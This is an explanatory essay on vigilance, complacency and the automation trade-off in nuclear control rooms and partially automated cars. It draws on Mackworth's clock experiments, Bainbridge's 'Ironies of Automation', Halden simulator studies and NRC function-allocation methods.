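# Keeping operators attentive to automation in nuclear plants, and what carries over to partially automated cars

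## Why it is hard to watch a machine that rarely fails

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches and intervenes while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Operators of nuclear power plants have worked this way for decades, and drivers of cars that steer and brake themselves now do too. In both jobs, the better the machine works, the less its supervisor has to do, and people with little to do tend to stop paying attention and to react slowly when the machine fails.

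Several features of nuclear plants seem to help operators stay attentive. For example, designers leave some tasks to people, and some automatic sequences wait for an operator's approval. But engineers adopted many of these features for other reasons, such as licensing or reliability, so it is unclear how well they keep operators attentive. It is also unclear whether the same methods could be used in cars.

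### The control room in normal operation

A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Reactivity measures whether the reaction is growing or shrinking. It equals (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive, and falls when it is negative. Control rods absorb neutrons, so moving them into the core lowers reactivity. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type, boron in the cooling water also absorbs neutrons and lowers reactivity.

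A typical shift has one or more licensed operators at the panels, a supervisor who directs them and a manager responsible for the whole plant. Regulators set the minimum crew. Other staff walk the plant and operate equipment that cannot be controlled from the control room.

Automatic systems do much of the minute-to-minute work in a nuclear plant. Plants commonly use closed-loop control for temperature, pressure and flow, according to *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), which the International Atomic Energy Agency compiled with experts from eight countries. In such a loop, a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts a valve or heater to close the gap. Many plants also automate whole sequences, such as start-up and shutdown. Plants that run at constant power need less sequence automation because they change mode less often.

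A protection system is separate from the ordinary controls. When a variable crosses a safe limit, the system scrams the reactor, quickly inserting the control rods to stop the chain reaction, and starts safeguards equipment such as emergency cooling. This is fully automatic almost everywhere because, according to the IAEA, regulators demand very high reliability. Operators usually have little scope to interfere, though countries differ on whether operators may adjust the limits or block an action. Some plants add limitation systems that act earlier to avoid a scram.

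In a quiet week, the crew does only a modest amount of manual work. Reactivity slowly falls as the fuel burns up, and operators of pressurised water reactors compensate by diluting the boron. They also test safety equipment to written procedures, change over pumps for maintenance, take readings and answer alarms. If something happens that no designer foresaw, they have to work out what it is. The IAEA experts expected this last duty to grow as automation took over the routine work, and they described the future operator as a "situation manager". They also warned that high levels of automation can disconnect people from the process, and that operators with too little stimulation can perform badly.

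### Partial driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its steering. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is an example. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car controls both, but the driver must supervise continuously. At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the driver may stop supervising but must take over when the car requests it. Cars at Levels 4 and 5 need no human fallback, though Level 4 cars can drive themselves only within set conditions.

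Tesla's Autopilot, a well-known Level 2 system, leaves the driver with heavier duties than its name suggests. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, citing the 2018 edition of the SAE standard, that a Level 2 driver must still detect and respond to objects and events on the road and act as the fallback for the automation. Apart from the automatic emergency braking that modern cars often have, the driver does alone what a nuclear plant divides between a crew and a protection system.

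### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he studied the operators' working conditions and then recreated them in a laboratory.

Mackworth's apparatus was a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face, one equal step each second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, there were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one for every hundred steps. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

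Observers missed markedly more skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. If they took a break at that point, they recovered fully. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. Accuracy fell by only about 10 percent over the first half-hour and then declined slowly. But the task was extremely simple, and nobody had to do it for a whole shift.

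Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. In one condition, people watched while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Shalev reports a sharp improvement when it arrived. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where observers had been told to expect more signals, and this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, summarize Mackworth's findings as showing that a salient interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If that is right, the telephone call worked because it broke the monotony, regardless of what the message said. This fits a later experiment they describe, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the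 slowing of reactions.

Cabrall and colleagues reviewed owners' manuals, websites and press releases for partially automated cars on sale around 2017. They found mostly written instructions and warnings, indirect sensing of the driver's involvement, and alerts that came after attention had lapsed. The written instructions are similar to the exhortation that did not help Mackworth's observers.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Signal detection theory, which they began to apply to the problem in the early 1960s, separates two factors that a count of misses combines. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the observer can tell a signal from a non-signal, measured as the distance between the means of the two distributions of sensory evidence divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. In 1963, one pair of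 researchers attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another pair attributed it to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate trace that disagreement through the later literature. They also take seriously a simpler explanation, that people look elsewhere or daydream for part of the watch. An inattentive observer reports neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

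The reason monitoring fails affects which remedy to choose. A camera can detect that a driver has looked away, but it is much less useful when the driver is looking at the road while thinking about something else, or sees something odd but has grown reluctant to act on it.

Applying the clock test to real work requires some caution. Control-room operators have colleagues, other tasks and audible alarms, and they may go years between serious faults, whereas Mackworth's pointer skipped every couple of minutes. The experiment shows that attention declines over time, but not how large the decline would be in a plant. A driver on an empty motorway is closer to the original set-up; Hemmerich and colleagues use a long, straight road with little traffic as their example of a vigilance task.

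### Complacency

A supervisor's attention starts to decline within an hour, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Over weeks or months, the supervisor also learns that the machine nearly always works correctly and can become complacent, checking it less than its actual reliability warrants.

Complacency is defined relative to the automation's real reliability. If a controller fails once in a thousand hours, a supervisor who checks it every minute will make 60,000 checks for each fault. Checking less often is sensible, and it becomes complacency only when the checks are too few for the failure rate and the harm a missed failure could do. Few supervisors know how often failures occur or how much harm one could do, and after an accident it is easy to label behaviour complacent even if it looked reasonable beforehand.

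Still, Cabrall and colleagues cite evidence of it on the road from an observational study in which Banks and co-workers filmed people driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The researchers judged that the car did not properly support the drivers in their new job of monitoring, and the drivers showed signs of complacency and over-trust. In an earlier simulator study by De Waard and co-workers, about half of the participants made errors of this kind when the automation failed in an emergency.

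### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge tied these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial process control, with some examples from aircraft. She reasoned step by step about what happens to the operator's job, and reported no new experiment. Her argument has shaped the field since.

The difficulty starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and tries to replace him with automation. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate, so the job can become an arbitrary collection of duties that nobody chose with human abilities in mind. In nearly every automated plant, the operator still has to monitor the automatic systems and take over when they go wrong.

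Mackworth had shown that people are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge took his work to mean that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Her claim is stronger than Mackworth's clock data, in which observers got worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them. Her argument, however, requires only that a human watcher will miss some rare events. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, but the same operator has to notice when the alarm system fails, and will not check it well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. The traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

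The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account. Nobody can therefore check its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how useful the operator's judgement is. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each hour to keep the level on target. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop.

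Operators have to take over from the automation when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it requires more skill than usual. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the process oscillates around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. He cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction, and fixing the correction adds to his workload.

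Operators find knowledge harder to recall when they rarely use it, just as their manual skill declines without practice. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

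She also worried that the next generation of operators would lack manual skills. The people monitoring the new systems of the early 1980s had once run plants by hand and could still draw on that experience, but their successors could not. The most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may therefore require the greatest investment in operator training. Experimenters have since tested parts of this argument in studies of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people intervene more slowly or less effectively after automation has been doing the task.

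Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be relied on to handle a fault that develops within a few seconds, as one can in a pressurised water reactor. Knowing the plant's recent state does not help them in that case, and only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built. Nuclear protection systems provide such a response for the faults their designers foresaw. In a Level 2 car, a steering error at motorway speed also leaves only seconds to respond, but the standard makes the driver responsible for handling it.

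Bainbridge's advice has not always matched the nuclear industry's. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a gradual loss of performance is hard to spot. Nine years later, IAEA experts recommended that systems fail gradually, so that operators do not suddenly have to control something they have seldom practised controlling. A system could in principle do both by signalling a fault at once, so that operators notice it, and losing its function slowly, so that they do not have to take over suddenly.

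### Presence, engagement and readiness

To say that a person is supervising a machine can mean several things, and three cases help to separate them.

If an operator is asleep at the desk, nobody is supervising the plant from that post, even though the roster lists a full crew and the chair is occupied. Supervision requires presence, meaning being at the post and awake.

A second operator is awake and looks at every panel. He copies the readings into the log each hour, but he could not tell a colleague why one temperature had risen since the morning. He is present but not engaged, because engagement means taking part in the task through decisions or actions that affect the outcome, and nothing in his shift has depended on him. He would also be poorly prepared to take over, since he does not understand the plant's state.

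The last operator has followed the plant closely, made the shift's decisions and knows what is wrong when a feedwater controller fails, but she has not worked the feedwater valve by hand for years. When she takes over, the water level swings above and below its target as she tries to correct it. She was present and engaged but not ready, because readiness requires both knowing the system's state well enough and having the skill to intervene correctly in the time available.

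Drivers fail in the same three ways. One dozes with a hand on the wheel, another looks at the road without noticing that the lane markings have ended, and a third sees the problem in time but oversteers. A measure that addresses one of these failures may not help with the others, so the following sections describe which of them each measure addresses.

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs the distinction. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that, when applied to AI decision systems, the phrase suggests safety without stating what the person can see, when they can intervene, or whether intervening has any real effect. The same questions apply to a reactor operator or a driver.

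### Six ways to keep a supervisor engaged

Cabrall and colleagues sorted proposals for keeping people engaged into six groups and checked how often each appeared in research on supervisory control, most of it from outside the car industry. The examples below come from their discussion of driving. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one study can recommend more than one approach.

| Approach | Example in a car | Share of studies |
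|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Skip Level 2 altogether | Under about 5% |
| Reduce the amount of supervision | Return control to the driver at fixed intervals | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Have driver and automation steer together, so that the driver still feels in charge | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward people | Teach drivers the system's limits; award points for good behaviour | About 50% |
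| Support the supervisor's thinking | Show clearly what state the automation is in | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Display the automation's limits in relation to the traffic ahead | About 70% or more |

The figures are rough. The team ran two searches on Google Scholar, went through the first 50 results of each and kept 34 publications, two of them about cars. Three raters, all co-authors, assigned each publication to a group. All three agreed on the best fit for only six publications, although at least two agreed on 27, and the statistical measure of their agreement was at a level conventionally called "fair". When the team weighted the raters' first and second choices, reducing the amount of supervision scored 33.5 points and supporting the supervisor's thinking scored 34, so the order among the leading groups means little. The shares also count recommendations,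 and a popular one may still fail in practice.

The list is more useful as an overview of the options, though it has gaps. The team worded its searches to favour measures that act before attention lapses, so the list covers few of the cameras and alarms that respond afterwards. The six groups also leave out giving the human more time, which is one of the main measures available to a nuclear plant but usually not to a car.

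The tiny share of papers that recommend avoiding the supervisory role should be interpreted with the most care, because Cabrall and colleagues concede that a search for ways of keeping attention in supervisory control was unlikely to find papers that argue against having a supervisor at all. After watching the Tesla drivers, Banks and co-workers argued that only driving and not driving are safe roles, and that designers should leave out the one in between. Cabrall and colleagues mention Ford and Waymo as companies that chose to skip this middle level of automation.

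## Does more automation leave people less able to step in?

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more of a task a machine does, the better the work should go when the machine works and the worse it should go when the machine fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Several ways of keeping supervisors engaged sacrifice some efficiency by giving work back to them, and that loss is easier to justify if the trade-off is real. Laboratory experiments broadly support the effect, but studies of licensed reactor operators have not found it, and researchers disagree about why.

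### Stages and levels of automation

To test the trade-off, researchers have to decide which of two systems is more automated. A widely used scheme, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, divides a task into four stages. A machine can do some or all of the work at each stage.

| Stage | In a control room | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition: gather and filter data | Bring the relevant water-level readings onto one screen | Detect the vehicle ahead |
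| Information analysis: combine the data into an assessment | Infer that a tank is leaking | Work out that the gap is closing |
| Decision and action selection: choose a response | Recommend closing a valve | Choose how hard to brake |
| Action implementation: carry it out | Close the valve | Apply the brakes |

The level of automation can also vary within a stage. At a low level of the decision stage, the machine offers the operator several options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. The level can differ between stages, so a machine might diagnose a fault completely but leave the response to a person.

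The degree of automation combines stages and levels. It rises when a machine takes on a later stage, works at a higher level within a stage, or both. This measure can rank systems, but it has no units, so one system can't be called twice as automated as another. Some pairs can't be ranked, such as a machine that makes a full diagnosis but gives no advice and one that makes no diagnosis but gives weak advice, because the first works at a higher level and the second at a later stage.

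### What laboratory experiments found

In an influential early test, Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked participants to make navigation decisions with an expert system, which did more or less of the deciding depending on the condition. When the system then failed, people who had had more help from it took longer to decide for themselves. They also had poorer situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). The results suggested that an intermediate level of automation was best, because it kept the person involved in the decision.

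Other small experiments gave conflicting answers. In 2014 a team pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA), and in 14 of them the participants were students. Three members of the team later summarised the meta-analysis in a reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

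Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by people's performance, treating any statistically insignificant difference as a tie. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. When there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

where n is the number of conditions, C is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and performance after a failure gets worse at each step. All three pairs are then in opposite orders, and tau is −1. If performance improves at each step, tau is +1.

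| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these averages are in the predicted direction, although the one for workload fell just short of statistical significance. The benefit of more automation in routine work is much clearer than the harm after a failure. Only five of the nine experiments on taking over found that more automation made people worse at it.

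The team also looked for a point where the harm begins. Six experiments had compared automation that only helps people understand a situation with automation that also helps choose the response. In those six, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the average for taking over fell to −0.90. The team concluded that people cope much worse with a failure if the machine has been choosing actions for them, and advised designers who worry about failures to keep people involved in deciding and acting.

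That advice is plausible, but the −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after people took over, and the same three researchers ran both. Tau also doesn't account for the size of an effect, so a delay of half a second counts as much as a delay of half a minute if both are statistically significant.

### Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator

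In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear crews. They used data from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and models the whole plant.

The automation was a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through a procedure. Eight crews used it while testing the plant's pressure relief system under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve failed to close.

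Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Workload did not fall, and crews did not handle the stuck valve significantly worse when they had more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

The experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe it in their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, alongside three other simulator studies that they reanalysed. In one of these, at a French simulator, people carried out procedures more efficiently with more automation, and their awareness, workload and handling of failures did not change. But most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system. A summary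 table in the slides lists them as licensed operators, which makes the evidence about real crews look stronger than it is.

In a Halden study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, using awareness scores, task performance, video, interviews and an expert who pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to lose track. They identified 17 probable cases, against 127 in which operators stayed in the loop, and after further review they concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the experiment did not vary the degree of automation, so it could not show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

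In the remaining study, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification by measuring how often and for how long controllers, protections and automatic sequences had acted, and how often operators had done the work instead. They could justify almost any classification by changing their formula. If experts cannot agree on which of two real tasks is more automated, they cannot use the lumberjack effect to predict which one will leave operators worse prepared.

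### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues argued that the 2020 paper had not tested the lumberjack effect properly, mainly because the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. The effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops working or gives wrong advice. A procedure system that still works may help the crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one may help more.

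Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define failure too narrowly. Most experiments switch the automation off or make it wrong for no apparent reason, whereas real automation often goes wrong because of something connected to it. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, the automatic throttle responded as designed to a faulty altimeter reading and reduced power during the approach, and the aircraft crashed.

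This wider definition is closer to what operators face, since a valve can realistically fail in the middle of a procedure. But a failed valve is a different problem from a procedure system that gives operators misleading guidance. The Halden result is therefore somewhat reassuring about faults in the plant, but much less so about faults in the automation that operators rely on.

The measure of situation awareness is also open to question. After each scenario, operators judged how important eight plant parameters had been. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A crew that was confused at the start of a scenario may have worked out what happened by the end.

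The operators' ratings did support the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop problems. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance had not changed. But the change in ratings was statistically stronger than the rise in situation awareness, which was borderline at p = 0.05. People can misjudge their own performance, so the ratings are not conclusive, but experienced operators may notice a growing difficulty before it affects their results.

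The experiment was also small. With eight crews each working under two conditions, a standard paired test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference between conditions only if the effect is very large, at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline in crews' ability to handle failures.

Crews may have been expecting trouble, too. Every scenario involved a valve that stayed open, so a crew that had seen one such fault had reason to look for another. Other experiments have found that people often miss an automated system's first failure and detect later ones better. Many laboratory studies also present several failures in one session, so they may underestimate the harm.

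Jamieson and Skraaning could still be right that expertise and teamwork protect crews. A licensed operator knows how the plant should behave and can notice a problem even if the procedure system does not flag it. A colleague may catch what one person misses. The experiment did not include novices or people working alone, so its results cannot separate these explanations from the nature of the task. A crew carrying out a test procedure has something to do throughout, unlike a crew watching a steady plant at night.

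### The argument with Kaber

The disagreement is partly about whether levels of automation are a useful idea. David Kaber, who has run several experiments on them, acknowledged in a position paper that results were inconsistent and that existing models might not describe operators in complex systems. He still wanted to keep the approach and make it more detailed, because it was convenient and designers had nothing better.

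Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that a convenient model is of little use if its predictions are poor. They accepted that the 2014 meta-analysis could guide the design of simple tasks, but pointed out that only four of its 18 experiments used participants other than students. Those four gave little support for the predicted effects. In one of them, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, so at most three tested professionals in their own field.

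Their reading of those four experiments is too confident, however. One had six participants and another had three in each condition. Experiments this small can miss a real effect, and the meta-analysis recorded statistically insignificant results as zero. Sarter and Schroeder's study of airline pilots in a full-scope simulator found that automation helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, but the meta-analysis included only the study's result for routine performance. The trade-off has therefore appeared in at least one group of highly trained professionals in a realistic setting.

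Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence from practice is more convincing. A working group for the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had based policies on fixed levels of cockpit automation and then dropped them. Pilots choose the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not fit a single scale from less to more automation. At a conference on oil drilling, Jamieson heard a presenter ask whether the audience found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. He and Skraaning have similar doubts about the SAE driving levels, which leave out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance even though both intervene in the driver's control of the car.

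Nobody has yet produced a well-tested alternative. Because new reactors are likely to be highly automated, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed research since 1983 on function allocation, the division of work between people and machines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the methods were still qualitative and descriptive. Designers will rarely find a figure for how much automating one more step would slow a crew's response.

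### Other nuclear experiments

Three other nuclear experiments compared degrees of automation, and their results also conflict. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) found the loss of situation awareness that the Halden experiment did not find. Their 20 participants, aged 20 to 27, were students of nuclear engineering and related subjects who had never operated a plant.

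The students had to deal with a broken steam generator tube. In a pressurised water reactor, water from the core runs through thin tubes in the steam generator and boils a separate supply of water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into that supply and can escape to the environment through a relief valve unless operators respond correctly and in time.

After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student handled the accident with three kinds of procedure. One was on paper, and another put the same pages on a screen with links between them. The most automated kind also displayed the readings and equipment needed for the current step. The researchers froze the simulation at a random moment and asked the students questions about the plant.

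The most automated procedures reduced the students' mental workload, but compared with paper, they lowered scores by about 19 percentage points on questions about the plant's current state and by about 18 points on questions about what would happen next. Moving the pages onto a screen alone lowered current-state scores by about 9 points. One possible reason is that people who receive a reading automatically don't see the others they would have come across while searching for it.

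In this experiment, as at Halden, the plant failed and the procedure system kept working, so what counted as a failure cannot explain why awareness fell here and rose at Halden. The difference could come from the participants or from the measure of awareness, since both differed. Qing's result also does not fit neatly with the idea that harm begins when a machine starts to choose actions, because the computer only found and displayed information and the students still became less aware of the plant's state.

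*Evaluation of operators' performance for automation design* (Lin, Yenn and Yang, 2009) compared an automatic and a semi-automatic mode in a simulated digital control room. Situation awareness was similar in both modes. The automatic mode was less mentally demanding but left participants frustrated. Participants were evenly split over which mode they preferred for generating and selecting options. Lin and colleagues recommended keeping operators involved in those functions, but their evidence for this was how participants felt about the work, not a loss of awareness in the automatic mode.

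The most recent of the three favours a high degree of automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, broke down the steps in operators' decision-making, designed automation schemes around them, and compared the schemes in a simulated steam generator task. High automation and "consensual operation" had the best combined effectiveness. The latter name suggests that the machine acts with the operator's agreement.

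A combined score is useful for choosing a design, but it can hide the trade-off between normal control and recovery from a failure. High automation will still score higher if it makes normal control much easier and recovery slightly harder. Whether it is the right choice depends on how often the automation fails and how much damage a slow recovery would do.

### Failures in partially automated cars

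Adaptive cruise control carries out all four stages for the car's speed, from detecting the vehicle ahead to applying the brakes. A Level 2 system also does this for steering. If letting a machine choose actions does the most harm to people's ability to step in, much of that harm already occurs when drivers use cruise control. The remaining question is how much more harm automated steering adds.

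Strand and co-workers tested this in a driving simulator in 2014. They compared drivers who had only automated speed control with drivers who also had automated steering, and made the car slow too little or not at all when it should have slowed. Drivers performed worse with both functions automated. They also coped worse when the car did not slow at all, but a complete failure leaves less time to respond and would be harder for anyone. In De Waard's 1999 study, the car also controlled both speed and steering, and many drivers mishandled an emergency.

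The main objection to the Halden study does not apply to these experiments, because in them the automation itself failed. They also resemble an important real hazard, a car that does not brake for something in its path.

More automation can sometimes improve a driver's awareness. Ma and Kaber found in 2005 that adaptive cruise control did, presumably because it left drivers more attention for the road. That benefit disappears when drivers have something else to do, such as talking on the phone. Carsten and co-workers found in 2012 that drivers of more automated cars became less engaged over time and gave more attention to other tasks. Automation can therefore help drivers who use the spare attention to watch the road, but they do not reliably do so.

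Driving experiments have rarely tested faults that arise from interactions between systems, such as a sensor that sends wrong data to a working controller. In 2024 Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on automated vehicles, sorted the failures by cause, and found only two studies of such faults. In most studies, the car entered a mode that the driver did not expect. Many others used a sudden failure that forced the driver to take over. Drivers may find interaction faults harder to recognise, because the car can appear to be working normally.

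### Trained crews and ordinary drivers

The evidence for the trade-off is stronger for drivers than for nuclear crews. Most laboratory participants were students who worked alone after brief training, so they were more like drivers than licensed operators. Many drivers have had no training on their car's automation, and they can pick up a phone whenever the road seems quiet. The experiments do not show how much slower a particular driver will be in a particular car, but they give carmakers good reason to expect that automating steering as well as speed will make some failures harder to handle.

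The trade-off remains unproven for licensed crews. The Halden experiment makes a very large effect unlikely when a crew is busy with a procedure and the automation keeps working. A moderate effect is still possible, and the operators' ratings and the airline pilot study are reasons to take it seriously. None of these simulator experiments reproduced the harder case, in which a crew has watched a steady plant for months and then has to deal with automation that gives wrong information. Researchers have therefore not yet measured the risk that plants guard against by keeping operators involved.

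## Leaving part of the control task to the human

The most direct way to keep operators involved is to leave them part of the work. To dilute the boron by hand, for example, an operator has to check how the reactor is behaving, decide how much water to add and watch the result. Copying readings into a log that the plant computer also keeps is make-work, because nothing in the plant depends on it.

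Leaving real work to operators also has drawbacks. They can make mistakes that affect the plant, and a task in one part of the plant does little to keep them informed about another. Designers therefore have to choose which tasks to leave to people. The best-known methods for choosing start with whether a person or a machine would do each task better, rather than which tasks would keep the operator attentive.

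### How designers divide the work

In a 1951 report on air navigation, the psychologist Paul Fitts published an influential guide to dividing tasks between people and machines. According to his list, which Dickerson and colleagues reproduce, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once.

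Some of these entries are out of date. Dickerson and colleagues point out that AI and adaptive systems now sometimes match or exceed people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. The IAEA experts cite an earlier objection from a 1963 paper by Jordan, who argued that such comparisons usually favour the machine, especially when they use numbers, and that people and machines are too different to compare in this way. Machines are consistent but inflexible, and people are the opposite.

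The list also compares abilities one at a time. A designer could give every task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better, and still leave the operator with one hour of work in an eight-hour shift.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later sponsored a more systematic method for nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) treats each allocation as a hypothesis for the design team to test. The team asks whether a function has to be automatic, whether automating it is technically feasible, whether a person has to do it and whether a person could. If the answers do not settle the allocation, the team considers which option is preferable. It can also split a function and assign the parts separately. Finally, it records what Pulliam and colleagues call the "residual role of man".

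The team then evaluates the result with six tests: whether people can meet the demands of the control task, whether the work suits human limits, whether the cost is acceptable, whether the wider human factors arrangements are adequate, whether operators have enough support for their thinking and, finally, whether job satisfaction is as high as it can be. The job satisfaction test probably comes closest of the six to assessing the job as a whole, though satisfaction is not the same as attention. A team that uses the method to review an existing control room omits the tests of job satisfaction, cost and human factors arrangements. The team could therefore find that operators can do all their tasks but not check whether those tasks give them enough to do.

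Pulliam and colleagues called the problem intractable and did not claim to have solved it. The IAEA experts, who based their report on this work, doubted that a real project would have the resources for so many stages of analysis for every function. They also thought the method neglected functions that people and machines share.

When a company applies to build a plant, NRC staff review its human factors work using a guide called NUREG-0711. The staff expect the company to allocate functions by a structured method, to repeat the analysis as the design develops, and to show that the result makes good use of people's physical and mental abilities. The guide's current edition dates from 2012, but according to Dickerson and colleagues, its main technical basis for function allocation is a literature review that accompanied the 1983 method. They question whether such old methods suit modern digital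 control rooms.

The IAEA's 1992 report is the most explicit about the operator's job as a whole. Its method sorts functions into those only a machine can do well enough, those a machine would do better, those people should do and those both should share. Designers then have to assess the whole job each operator is left with, including mental workload, intellectual challenge, motivation, status, career prospects and use of skills. If the job is unacceptable, they have to change the allocation or choose different people for the job.

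Keeping operators attentive is one of the stated reasons for leaving them part of the control task. The IAEA experts warn that large amounts of computer control can turn a skilled operator into a "disinterested machine minder", and that too little work leads to boredom and inattention. In a passage about controls that prevent scrams and smooth out changes in load, they also say that designers may deliberately limit automation so that operators keep essential skills. This reason concerns readiness, and the passage names no plant that limited automation for it.

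Yet the experts also recommend automating tasks that follow a fixed procedure first. They call this work "hard manual" control, because a person who carries out each step exactly as written acts much like a machine component. "Soft manual" control includes diagnosing faults, planning and devising new strategies. Automating the hard manual work would remove the dullest part of the job, but that may be most of the job in a quiet week. Few faults need diagnosing then, so an operator with only soft manual duties might have almost nothing to do until something went wrong.

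The report gives two examples of how automation had already changed the work. In France, utilities automated the periodic testing of reactor protection systems to reduce errors. In Germany, the large-scale introduction of limitation systems largely turned control-room staff from operators into observers and managers of long accidents. Both changes may well have made the plants safer, since a mistake during a test can disable protection or cause an unnecessary scram. But they also took away work that had kept the crew involved, which suggests that reliability often takes priority over engagement when the two conflict.

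### Who may change a reactor's power

US regulations reserve some control-room actions for licensed operators. Under 10 CFR 50.54(i), a company may not let anyone else manipulate a reactor's controls, with exceptions such as trainees working under supervision. The regulations define controls as equipment whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power. The switches that move the control rods are one example. Under 10 CFR 50.54(j), people may operate other equipment that could affect reactivity or power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls.

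The turbine is an example of such equipment. In a pressurised water reactor, opening the turbine valves draws more steam from the steam generators, which cools the water returning to the core. Cooler water increases reactivity, so the reactor's power rises until it matches the new demand. Someone who adjusts the turbine can therefore change the reactor's power without moving a control rod.

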